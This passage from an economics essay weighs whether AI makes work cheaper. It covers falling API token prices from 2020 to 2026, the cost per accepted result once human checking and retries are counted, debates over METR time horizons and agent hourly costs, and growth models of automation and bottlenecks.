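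This makes the division between hardware and algorithms somewhat artificial. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the problem is small for AI companies' own measurements, because they probably compare algorithms every few months at roughly their current scale. It is a bigger problem for anyone who expects answers to keep getting three times cheaper each year even if the supply of chips stops growing.

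### List prices from 2020 to early 2026

OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020, and Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Du's headline result is this 600-fold fall in price, or about fourfold a year. The price of a given quality of answer fell even faster, because Gemini 2.0 Flash is a far better model than GPT-3.

Du collected 62 list prices from seven companies and divided the models into three groups by input price:

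| Group | Input price per million tokens | Price halves every | Price falls each year by | Variation the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.1 years | 47% | 19% |
| Middle | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 36% | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.6 years | 18% | 3% |

These rates are slower than those Gundlach and colleagues report, but they don't account for improvements in quality. A middle-priced model in 2026 can do much more than one from 2023, so the customer gets a better model as well as a lower price.

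The groups are also a problem. Du defines a flagship model as one that costs more than $5, so a model drops out of the group once its price falls to $5, and the group's average can never fall below that. Du applies the definitions inconsistently, since the example for the middle group starts with GPT-4 at $30, a flagship price. The trends explain so little of the variation that the half-lives are rough descriptions at best. Du concludes that there is no steady trend for flagship models.

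Du found that the price per token of models with long reasoning is on average 31.5 times that of others, and thinks this reflects market power more than the cost of running the models. Du's evidence is that DeepSeek launched its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI was charging $15 for o1. This suggests o1 had a large mark-up, but it doesn't prove that reasoning is cheap, because R1 could be a less costly model to run, and the extra cost of reasoning comes mostly from the number of tokens used.

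### Did prices rise or fall in 2026?

OpenAI's list prices rose and then partly fell back. TestingCatalog (2025) gives the prices of GPT-5.2 at its launch in December 2025, and MindStudio gives the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's list price is $10 for input and $50 for output (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*). The last column averages the input and output prices using Epoch AI's ratio of three input tokens to one output token.

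| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | $1.75 | $14 | $4.81 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | $21 | $168 | $57.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | $4 | $20 | $8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | $10 | $50 | $20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | $8 | $40 | $16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | $2 | $10 | $4 |

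OpenAI's best standard model cost more than three times as much per token in November 2026 as it had a year earlier. Its model for everyday work, GPT-6.2 Sol, cost 17% less than GPT-5.2. Stegmüller reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* that OpenAI cut Astra's price by a fifth in November and left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI also cut the price of Astra's cached input by 60%, which matters more for agents.

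The Pro version is an exception to the rise in prices at the top. GPT-5.2 Pro averaged $57.75, while MapleHill Labs lists GPT-6.2 Astra Pro at the same price per token as ordinary Astra. An answer from Astra Pro could still cost more, because a Pro model may use many more tokens.

GPT-6 Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, but used only about a third as many tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests of coding agents. MindStudio reports that a coding task cost about the same with either model, and that Astra scored slightly higher. For short questions that need little reasoning, the saving in tokens is smaller, so Astra was more expensive.

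Businesses seem to have paid less per token despite higher prices for the top models. Noren (2026), in *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million*, cites data from the payments company Ramp, whose customers' average price fell by three quarters in a year. Even if no prices change, an average like this falls when companies move routine work to cheaper models or when agents resend the same text and pay the lower cached rate.

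None of these figures gives the price at constant quality for 2026, and Gundlach and colleagues' data stop in November 2025. The price of GPT-5.2's performance has almost certainly fallen since then, because Sol is a newer model with a lower average price. OpenAI also promises better results with fewer output tokens in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The list prices establish only the 17% fall. Whether the fall was again five- to tenfold depends on how many tokens Sol and its cheaper competitors need to match GPT-5.2 on the same tasks.

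## Whether AI does a task more cheaply than a person

An employer who buys an AI answer for a few cents still has to find out whether it is right, and has to pay again if it isn't. The figure to compare with a wage is therefore the cost per accepted result, which came to $4.20 for the 10-cent contract clause in the first section. If every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, the formula is:

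*cost per accepted result* = (*a* + *k*) / *p*

Here *a* is the cost of an attempt, *k* is the cost of checking it, and *p* is the probability that it succeeds. One success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, and the employer pays for every attempt and every check.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines a similar measure, the expected cost of a correct solution, and applies it to human experts as well as models. If an expert nearly always succeeds, the cost is roughly the expert's wages for the time the problem takes. The cost is infinite for a model that never succeeds, regardless of the price of its tokens.

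### Five minutes of checking

*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on 690 office tasks in a simulated company with a calendar, an inbox, a customer list, a project board and website statistics. A program graded each task by comparing the final state of these records with the correct state. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks at an average cost of 35.5 cents per task.

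Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour spends five minutes checking each task. Each accepted result then costs ($0.355 + $5.00) / 0.977 = $5.48, and 93% of that is the employee's time. Halving the price of the AI would save 18 cents per accepted result, and making it free would save 36 cents. Halving the checking time would save $2.56, bringing the cost down to $2.92.

Checking also changes which model is the best buy. The last three columns are calculations from Styles and Miller's data:

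| Model | Success | Harmful actions | Price per attempt | Cost per correct result, no checking | With five minutes' checking | No checking, $100 per harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.7% | 1.9% | $0.355 | $0.36 | $5.48 | $2.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 2.9% | $0.076 | $0.08 | $5.32 | $3.12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 88.0% | 6.8% | $0.022 | $0.025 | $5.71 | $7.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 70.7% | 21.4% | $0.003 | $0.004 | $7.08 | $30.27 |

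An attempt by Qwen3.5 costs less than a hundredth as much as one by Fable 5, but when the cost of checking is included, each accepted result from Qwen3.5 costs 29% more.

Styles and Miller didn't time people on the same tasks, so these costs can't be compared directly with the cost of a person doing the work. If a person's time costs $60 an hour, using Fable 5 and spending five minutes checking its work saves money only on tasks that would take a person more than about five and a half minutes. One of the tasks is to push back the day's first meeting by two hours, which most people could do in less than a minute. For tasks like that, the AI is cheaper only if the check is very quick or skipped.

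The prices in the table are a little high, because Styles and Miller estimated tokens from the length of the text and ignored discounts for cached input. The success rates would probably be lower in a real office. The simulated inbox holds only 500 emails, and the tasks and their answers have been available to download since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### When nobody notices the mistake

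If no one checks the results, a correct one from Fable 5 costs 36 cents instead of $5.48, but wrong ones go uncaught. In 1.9% of tasks the model did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person. If fixing each harmful action costs $100 on average, that adds $1.90 to the cost of each task, and the total is still less than half the cost with checking. A $5 check on every task saves money only if a harmful action costs more than about $263 ($5 / 0.019), assuming the employee catches every one before it takes effect. For Qwen3.5, which did harm in a fifth of tasks, the threshold is $23.

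Checkers miss some errors, which makes the cost per accepted result look lower. If the employee approved everything after five minutes, that cost would drop to $5.36 for Fable 5, because the failures would count as accepted work. The effect is much larger with a weak model. If half of 100 drafts are wrong and the checker misses half of the errors, the employer accepts 75 drafts and pays a third less for each, but a third of them are faulty. A low cost per accepted result therefore means little without the error rate among those results.

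### Retrying a failed task

The formula also assumes that a failed task is as likely to succeed on a second try as any other task is on its first. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, contradicts this. In METR's tests on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

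*h1* (2026), a paper on automated theorem proving, reports a more extreme example. Researchers ran GPT-5.5 eight times on each of two problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It produced an acceptable proof in seven runs on one problem and in one run on the other. The average success rate is 50%, so the formula gives about four runs to get both proofs, but using each problem's own success rate gives about nine. The sixteen runs cost $7,939 in total.

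The difference greatly affects how much an employer saves. Suppose a two-hour task costs $120 in wages, an AI attempt costs $1.30, and a ten-minute check costs $10. With a 50% success rate, the formula gives a cost of $22.60, a saving of 81%. But suppose the tasks divide into thirds as they did for GPT-5, and the model has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at a task in the mixed third. The employer can't tell in advance which tasks the model will always fail, so at some point has to stop trying and pay a person. With one AI attempt before a person takes over, the average cost is $71. With two or three attempts it is about $67, a saving of 44%, and a fourth costs more than it saves. Nearly all of the $67 is human labour.

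### Cheaper ways to check

An employer can also pay for a second AI model to criticise the first one's work. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports tests of this on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. With one critic, agents got 62.7% of the tasks right at 47 cents per attempt. With four critics, they got 65.8% right at 62 cents.

The extra critics raised the cost per correct result from 75 to 94 cents. They still pay for themselves if each failure costs the employer more than about $4.80, or slightly less than five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour. But more criticism doesn't reliably help. A second round raised the score of the model Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

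In some fields a program can check the result for almost nothing. Mathematicians can write proofs in a language such as Lean, and the software accepts a proof only if every step follows. The remaining human work is to state the problem correctly.

Writing a checking program is expensive. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes agents working on faults in simulated circuits. Each solved task used a few tens of kilojoules of electricity, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at American industrial prices. The largest cost was labour, which the researchers did not measure. To get comparable results, they had to write and calibrate a separate checking script for each type of task and make sure that one run couldn't read another's answers. If a script takes 20 hours at $60 an hour, it adds $12 per task over 100 tasks and about a cent per task over 100,000. Automatic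 checking is therefore most economical for large batches of uniform work.

### Are agents getting more expensive by the hour?

AI agents now attempt tasks that take people hours or days, and a single attempt can cost many dollars. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. These horizons have grown exponentially, and people often extrapolate them to forecast when AI will do a week's or a year's work.

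The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), pointed out that such forecasts leave out cost. He defined a model's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the horizon. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a task of that length costs $20 to complete, its hourly cost is $10, however long the model runs.

Ord took his figures from a METR chart that shows how each model's horizon grows with the money it can spend. A person's curve is roughly a straight line, because eight hours of work cost about eight times as much as one. A model's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Ord marked two points on each curve:

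- The sweet spot is where the hourly cost is lowest.
- The saturation point is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the models cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), compared with $120 an hour for the human engineers. The models cost much more near the limit of what they could do. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks of an hour and a half, the limit of its range, and still failed half the time.

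Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that METR's trend is rising faster than the length of task worth paying a model to do. He acknowledged that the chart covers few models, that he didn't plot hourly cost against release date, and that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of the older, expensive o1.

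A 2026 reply to Ord uses METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it takes the successful runs on tasks that are 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as the model's 50% horizon. It multiplies the tokens in each run by the average of the model's input and output prices, then divides the result by the cost of having a person do the same task. The typical ratio for frontier models is about 3%, or $3.60 for an hour of work that would cost $120 from a person, and it isn't higher for newer models.

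The two methods give very different prices for the same model. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29, but on the chart Ord used, GPT-5 needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. That budget is the most a model may spend on any one task, and most successful runs cost far less. METR also fits the horizon to results on tasks of every length, so an expensive success on a four-hour task helps raise a horizon of an hour and a half. Ord in effect divides the price of the four-hour task by an hour and a half. According to the reply, Ord's method overstates the cost by a factor of 9 to 64, depending on the model.

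The reply also tests what happens when a company limits its spending on each task. For each task length, it estimates the probability that the model succeeds and the probability that a success stays within the limit, then multiplies the two. The affordable horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least 50%. Since 2024, this horizon has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether spending is limited to 1/4 of the human cost, limited to 1/32 of it, or not limited at all.

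This is the most useful result for an employer, because a spending limit also caps the cost of failures. If a company stops every attempt at 1/32 of the human cost and half of them succeed, it spends at most 6.25% of the human cost on AI for each success. The 3% ratio excludes failed runs. Including them raises the ratio for models whose failed runs are expensive, such as o1 and o3, but it still shows no upward trend.

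Better price data for OpenAI's models and more models on the chart would settle part of the disagreement. The rest is about which cost matters. Ord's method shows roughly what budget a model needs to reach its headline horizon, which is useful for judging how much METR's trend relies on high spending. The reply shows what typical successes cost, which is closer to what an employer wants to know. The reply is more convincing on that question because nobody has to buy the last, most expensive improvement.

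People can also confuse a rising bill with a rising hourly cost. Suppose a model does a one-hour task for $3 that a person would do for $100, and its successor does an eight-hour task for $24 that a person would do for $800. The bill has grown eightfold, but the AI still costs 3% as much as the person. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most AI progress in 2025 was probably of this kind. The numbers in its charts are invented to illustrate the idea, so they aren't evidence that this happened.

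Neither Ord nor the reply includes the cost of checking the AI's work. If each attempt costs 3% of the human price, checking it costs another 10%, and half of attempts succeed, then having the AI retry until it succeeds costs an average of 26% of the human price. If a person instead redoes every task the AI fails on its first attempt, the average rises to 63%.

The cost of human labor is also uncertain. METR's experts were skilled contractors who were new to each task, and someone who already knew the project would probably have been faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the difference between individual experts would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If METR overestimated the time people needed by that factor, the 3% ratio would become 7%. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every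 version of the analysis.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they come with clear instructions and an automatic test of success. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in May it still considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further METR update published in November, used much longer and more open-ended tasks. One required models to design new ways of evaluating AI. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the measured cost per accepted result for that task is infinite.

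### The budget at which people become cheaper

The flattening curves in Ord's chart matter more when a job has no natural end, such as making a program as fast as possible. For such work, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent does better on smaller budgets, and the person does better on larger ones.

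METR compared the cost of AI and human work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the shortest time. Two leading contributors suggested that a 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then let AI agents spend up to about $10,000 each. The best one, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a speedup of about 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People would achieve about 4% for the same money.

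Yet the same agents were more cost-effective than people on small budgets, with expenditure horizons of up to about $3,300. That is far less than the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had already put into the contest.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, while the $2,500 covers only the contributors' time. But free experiments wouldn't have changed the result much, because a 1.5% speedup is worth only about $3,750 of human work. The contest's maintainer also thought only about 70% of the agents' changes were good enough to adopt. METR didn't test the stronger models that came out around that time or measure people working with AI, which is how most researchers use it.

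### Writing training tasks

AI companies pay experts to write practice tasks for their models. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to five AI agents. Each agent had 45 minutes to write a task that another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, could solve sometimes but not always. The task also had to include a working test of the answer and could not just copy an existing task.

Most attempts failed. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5.77 per attempt and produced 10 usable tasks in 48 attempts, so each usable task cost $27.69. DeepSeek's own agent cost 50 cents per attempt and produced 5, at $4.81 each. Giving Kimi K3 four times as long roughly tripled the number of usable tasks but left the cost of each almost unchanged, at $12.62 compared with $11.88.

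These prices leave out most of the checking. Luo and colleagues didn't count the calls to the target model during an attempt, the six trial runs that established whether a finished task was suitably difficult, or the AI judge that looked for defects. If each attempt also needed five minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, a usable task would cost about $52 from GPT-5.6 Sol and $53 from DeepSeek, which would lose its price advantage because it fails more often.

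The job closely resembles paid work, since companies buy such tasks one at a time against similar criteria. But Luo and colleagues don't report what a person would charge for it. At $60 an hour, $27.69 pays for about 28 minutes of an expert's time, and few experts could build a working environment, a problem and a reliable test that quickly. The AI is probably cheaper, but nobody has measured by how much.

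### Calculations in theoretical physics

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different areas of physics. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run programs, solved 49 of them for $116.28, or $2.37 per correct answer. *TheoPhysEval* estimates that a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less without AI, and that physicists from neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. At $60 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $480, about 200 times the model's cost per correct answer.

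That ratio leaves out checking, because the researchers already had the answers. A physicist with a new problem doesn't, and might spend two hours testing the result against known cases or redoing part of the calculation. The last column adds $120 per attempt for this:

| Agent | Problems solved | Cost per correct answer | With two hours' checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | $2.37 | $125 |
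| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | $5.23 | $136 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | $2.79 | $179 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | $1.39 | $224 |

Including the cost of checking its answers, Astra costs about a quarter as much as the expert. DeepSeek has the lowest cost per correct answer only if someone else can identify its 27 correct answers for free.

Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. If the model is more reliable than the person checking it, a two-hour human check adds less than its price suggests, and a physicist might do better to compare answers from two different models.

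The human time is an estimate, and each agent attempted the full set only once. The problems resemble real research work, and many are variations on published calculations that a professor might give a new graduate student. But Chandra and colleagues chose problems with definite answers, and finding such problems is a large part of a physicist's job. In their experience, current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when they get stuck.

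### Speed

Even when AI isn't much cheaper, it may be worth using because it is faster. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Agents write much of their code in one go and need to look up less.

Failures reduce this advantage too. GPT-5.6 Sol took 42 minutes for each attempt to produce a training task, but 202 minutes for each usable task. An employer can save time by running attempts in parallel. If attempts are independent, ten of them have about a 90% chance of producing at least one usable task within 42 minutes. The ten attempts cost $58, about twice the average cost of one usable task, although they may produce several. In the Putnam test, stopping the other runs on a problem once one had found a proof would have cut the bill from $7,939 to $5,839.

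Adding people is harder than adding agents, so human review can limit how much work gets done. Suppose an agent does an hour's work in six minutes and an employee then takes ten minutes to check it. The result is ready in 16 minutes, nearly four times as fast as if the employee had done the work. Even if the agent finished instantly, the result would be ready only six times as fast. The employee could still approve no more than six results an hour, however many agents were running.

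## Whether cheap computation makes production cheap

Even if AI does a task for a small fraction of a person's wage, the goods people make with it become cheap only if such tasks account for most of their cost, or if AI also lowers the other costs. Some people who build or study AI expect it both to do tasks this cheaply and to lower the other costs.

### Intelligence at the price of electricity

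In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman predicts that the cost of intelligence will eventually fall close to the cost of electricity. He assumes that robots will take over building data centres. People would make the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots would then dig up minerals, drive trucks and run factories to build more robots, chip factories and data centres. Fortune (2025) quoted him in July as saying that the industry was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter".

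Electricity makes up about 7% of a large data centre's cost, so computing would become about 14 times cheaper if every other cost vanished. The price of AI answers has recently fallen five- to tenfold a year, and at that rate a 14-fold fall takes less than two years. Some other costs would also remain, because landowners and mine owners would still charge for what they own and investors would still want a return.

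Altman's argument can't show that cheap thinking leads to cheap goods, because he assumes that robots have already made some very complicated goods cheap.

The independent researcher Carl Shulman starts from the human brain, which runs on 20 watts. In the podcast interview 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he asks what would happen if machines matched both its abilities and its energy use. At 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour, an hour of such thinking would use 0.17 cents of electricity, while millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour. His argument has four premises:

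1. AI can learn every job that people can learn, and do it as well as the best of them.
2. Computers can become about as energy-efficient as brains.
3. Robots can do physical work, so a shortage of workers no longer limits the number of factories.
4. Machines can build more machines quickly. Living things show that fast copying is physically possible, since duckweed can double in a couple of days.

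This argument depends much more on whether software can do the jobs than on energy efficiency. Shulman thinks an H100 chip does roughly as much computation as a brain. The chip and its share of the data centre use about 85 times as much power as a brain, but that power costs only 14 cents an hour. Even renting the chip, at $2.74 an hour, costs little next to $100 an hour.

Shulman also estimates how much AI labour the Earth could support. Capturing 5% to 10% of the sunlight that reaches the planet would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 brain-sized AIs. At $100 an hour, their work would cost about $44 billion a year per person, which he rounds up to more than $50 billion. But nobody would pay $100 an hour for a fifty-thousandth assistant, and Shulman notes that the value of arithmetic didn't grow in step with its use.

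### Hanson's model of machines replacing workers

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, by the economist Robin Hanson, puts similar ideas into a standard growth model. In the model, each job makes the others more valuable. A computer that keeps the accounts, for example, makes a good manager more useful. Wages therefore rise while computers do only a few jobs. Once a computer can replace a worker at the same cost, investors keep adding machines until an additional machine earns only what it costs. From then on, wages fall along with the price of computers.

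The steady growth rate of the economy in his simplest model is:

*g* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*d*) / (1 − β − γ)

Here *a* is the growth of general technology, *h* is population growth and *d* is the logarithmic rate at which computer prices fall. The Greek letters measure how much output depends on each input: α for human labour, β for ordinary capital and γ for computers.

Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, labour grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years. If labour receives 25% of income, computers 2% and other capital 50%, the economy grows 4.3% a year. When machines can do all human work, labour's 25% goes to computers instead. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months. If people keep a 5% share, perhaps because customers like being served by a human, output doubles every 27 months.

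All the extra growth in this example comes from the falling price of computers. If *d* were zero, growth after full automation would be 0.01 / 0.23, or 4.3%, the same as before. The assumed fall of 29% a year is close to the recent trend for AI chips, but Hanson also assumes that machines never wear out and that factories can make them instantly. He mentions his earlier projection that world output might start doubling every one to two years around 2025, which didn't happen.

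### How far cheap thinking can lower a price

Suppose AI makes some of the tasks behind a product *k* times cheaper. If those tasks made up a share *s* of its cost and nothing else changes, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is:

1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

If the tasks' share of the product's cost, *s*, is 30%, making them ten times cheaper lowers the product's cost by 27%. Making them a thousand times cheaper lowers it by 29.97%, and making them free lowers it by 30%. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from the first tenfold fall in the tasks' cost.

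The share *s* should include thinking done by suppliers. If a furniture maker spends 30% of its costs on wood, and planning and paperwork make up 30% of the sawmill's costs, free computation also takes 9% off the furniture maker's costs by making wood cheaper. The cost of people checking the AI's work doesn't belong in *s*, because it remains even when computation is free.

The table shows a table that sells for $100, with suppliers' costs included and no profit.

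| | Thinking | Physical work | Materials, energy and land | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $30 | $40 | $30 | $100 |
| Free computation, nothing else changes | $0 | $40 | $30 | $70 |
| A new design and process also save a fifth of the other inputs | $0 | $32 | $24 | $56 |
| Robots also make physical work four times cheaper | $0 | $8 | $24 | $32 |
| The same, but materials, energy and land double in price | $0 | $8 | $48 | $56 |
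| Free computation only, and the other inputs cost half as much again | $0 | $60 | $45 | $105 |

Reorganising production or adding robots can cut the cost by much more than 30%, but a 43% rise in the price of the other inputs would cancel the saving from making thinking free.

Reorganisation costs money and takes time. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory that installs more flexible machinery and also has to change people's jobs, its supplier agreements, how information moves around and what it rewards workers for.

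*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a firm gives each task to whichever worker or AI has the lowest cost after allowing for risk. In this model, a slow fall in the cost of AI may change nothing for years and then shift a whole task to AI at once. Under some conditions, the firm also needs fewer layers of managers.

### Substitution and bottlenecks

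When one input gets cheaper, firms usually use more of it and less of the others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily they make this switch. In the basic model that Bontadini and colleagues start from, the amount of AI a firm uses per worker is proportional to (wage / price of AI)^σ.

Suppose AI becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor (σ) is 0.5, firms use about three times as much AI per worker, and their spending on AI relative to wages falls to about a third of its previous level. If σ is 1.25, they use about 18 times as much AI per worker, and their spending on AI relative to wages nearly doubles.

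If producers can substitute computation for other inputs, cheaper computation can lower a product's price by more than computation's share of the cost. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and other prices unchanged, free computation would cut the price of the $100 table by 51%, compared with 30% without substitution. With an elasticity of one or more, the price could fall to zero, because the maker could keep replacing wood with computation. That is impossible for a table, which has to be made of something, and many other goods also need some minimum of materials or physical work.

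The other inputs can also become more expensive, as the economist William Baumol pointed out in the 1960s. When workers in some industries become more productive, wages rise in other industries too. A school still needs about as many teachers as before and has to pay them more, so education becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. People also spend a smaller share of their income on things that have become cheap. Farming was once most of the economy and is now a small part of it, so a further fall in the cost of growing food makes little difference to most people's budgets.

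Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". A computer can solve huge systems of equations, but a person still has to decide which ones are worth solving. The problem is harder for a whole economy than for one furniture maker, which can buy more wood and hire more carpenters with the money it saves on design. Suppose AI provides unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share *s* of the economy, while the quantity of everything else stays the same. In the standard formula with a constant elasticity below one, output is multiplied by:

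(1 − *s*) to the power −σ/(1 − σ)

| Share of the economy that becomes free | Output multiplies by, if σ = 0.2 | If σ = 0.5 | If σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 2 | 16 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 | 10,000 |

Software is about 2% of the American economy, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary of Jones's essay. Unlimited free software would therefore add little to output at any of these elasticities. The summary also describes a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. That matches the table's result for an elasticity of 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same automation would double GDP, so the 19% figure is a weak forecast without good evidence on the elasticity.

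The formula also leaves out what displaced workers do next. If AI did half of all jobs and the displaced workers moved into the other half, output could double even with inputs used in fixed proportions, provided the workers had the necessary skills, land and equipment.

The history of computing supports the bottleneck argument. Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, as it has since 1870. In slides for a talk on his essay, he shows that information technology has earned roughly 3% to 4.5% of the economy's income since 1985, because the price of computing fell about as fast as its use grew.

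Nordhaus also treats substitution as the key question in his study of a possible economic "singularity", a point after which growth keeps accelerating. In one of his simulations, described in Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, the number of workers is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Growth speeds up because machines earn a rising share of income, even though the pace of innovation never changes. Nordhaus tested six signs of such an acceleration approaching, and the data contradicted four. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing. But he published the first version of the study in 2015, so his data come from before AI could do much office work.

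Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87% of the productivity growth in American private businesses between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any new tasks. The exact percentage deserves little trust, because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

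Their model also shows why the savings from automation can arrive late. If a machine gradually becomes cheaper, a firm switches to it when it costs the same as the worker, so the firm saves nothing at first. The savings come later, as the machine improves faster than a person would have. Production costs might therefore change little in the first years after AI takes over a task, although AI that suddenly does a task for 3% of a wage would save much more at once.

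### Evidence from software and the national accounts

Software is a good test of whether AI makes production cheaper, because programmers use AI heavily and a program needs no physical materials. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

A bottleneck could produce that gap. If coding makes up 36% of the work behind a release, and programmers do it 2.8 times as fast while the rest takes as long as before, releases rise by 30%. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%. This is a rough illustration, because the 180% increase behind the 2.8 figure is the top of a range. Releases also vary in size and quality, and counting them doesn't measure what they cost or what customers paid.

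Bontadini and colleagues say no official index captures the fall in the price of AI services, partly because companies buy AI through cloud subscriptions, which the national accounts usually treat as running costs rather than investment. In a preliminary draft, they build a trial index. Their estimates of how firms respond to prices suggest that many businesses haven't yet reorganised enough to benefit from AI, or still face bottlenecks elsewhere, even though its price alone would lead us to expect wide adoption.

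Forecasts for the next decade also differ. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who estimate 0.7 points. After ten years, productivity would be about 1% higher on the first estimate and 7% on the second, and neither gain would make goods in general cheap.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks too?

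Shulman thinks many economists reject his conclusion because they don't really accept his starting point, which is AI that can learn any job a person can. They object that a company with unlimited AI researchers would still need managers, marketers and entrepreneurs. But people learn to do those jobs, so this kind of AI could too. If good robots took longer to arrive, AI could direct human workers through the cameras and microphones on their phones.

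He also doubts that a preference for human service would preserve many jobs. A robot nanny could look after a child day and night and draw on experience with millions of other children. If incomes are fairly equal, an hour of a human nanny's time costs a parent about what they earn in an hour. Few parents would pay that much for what he expects to be worse care.

Shulman attributes the slow growth of the past 50 years to the narrow range of tasks computers could do, which meant that extra computing soon ran out of valuable uses. He estimates that each doubling of computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. As computers become able to do more kinds of work, he expects the revenue increase to approach a full doubling, just as an economy with twice as many people and enough equipment produces about twice as much.

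Jones and Tonetti agree that growth could explode once machines do everything, but how soon depends on the pace of automation. If automation continues at the pace of American business since 1950, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, a sign that it stops being realistic before then. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), by Bayesian Investor, forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because its author thinks automation will come much earlier than Jones will consider.

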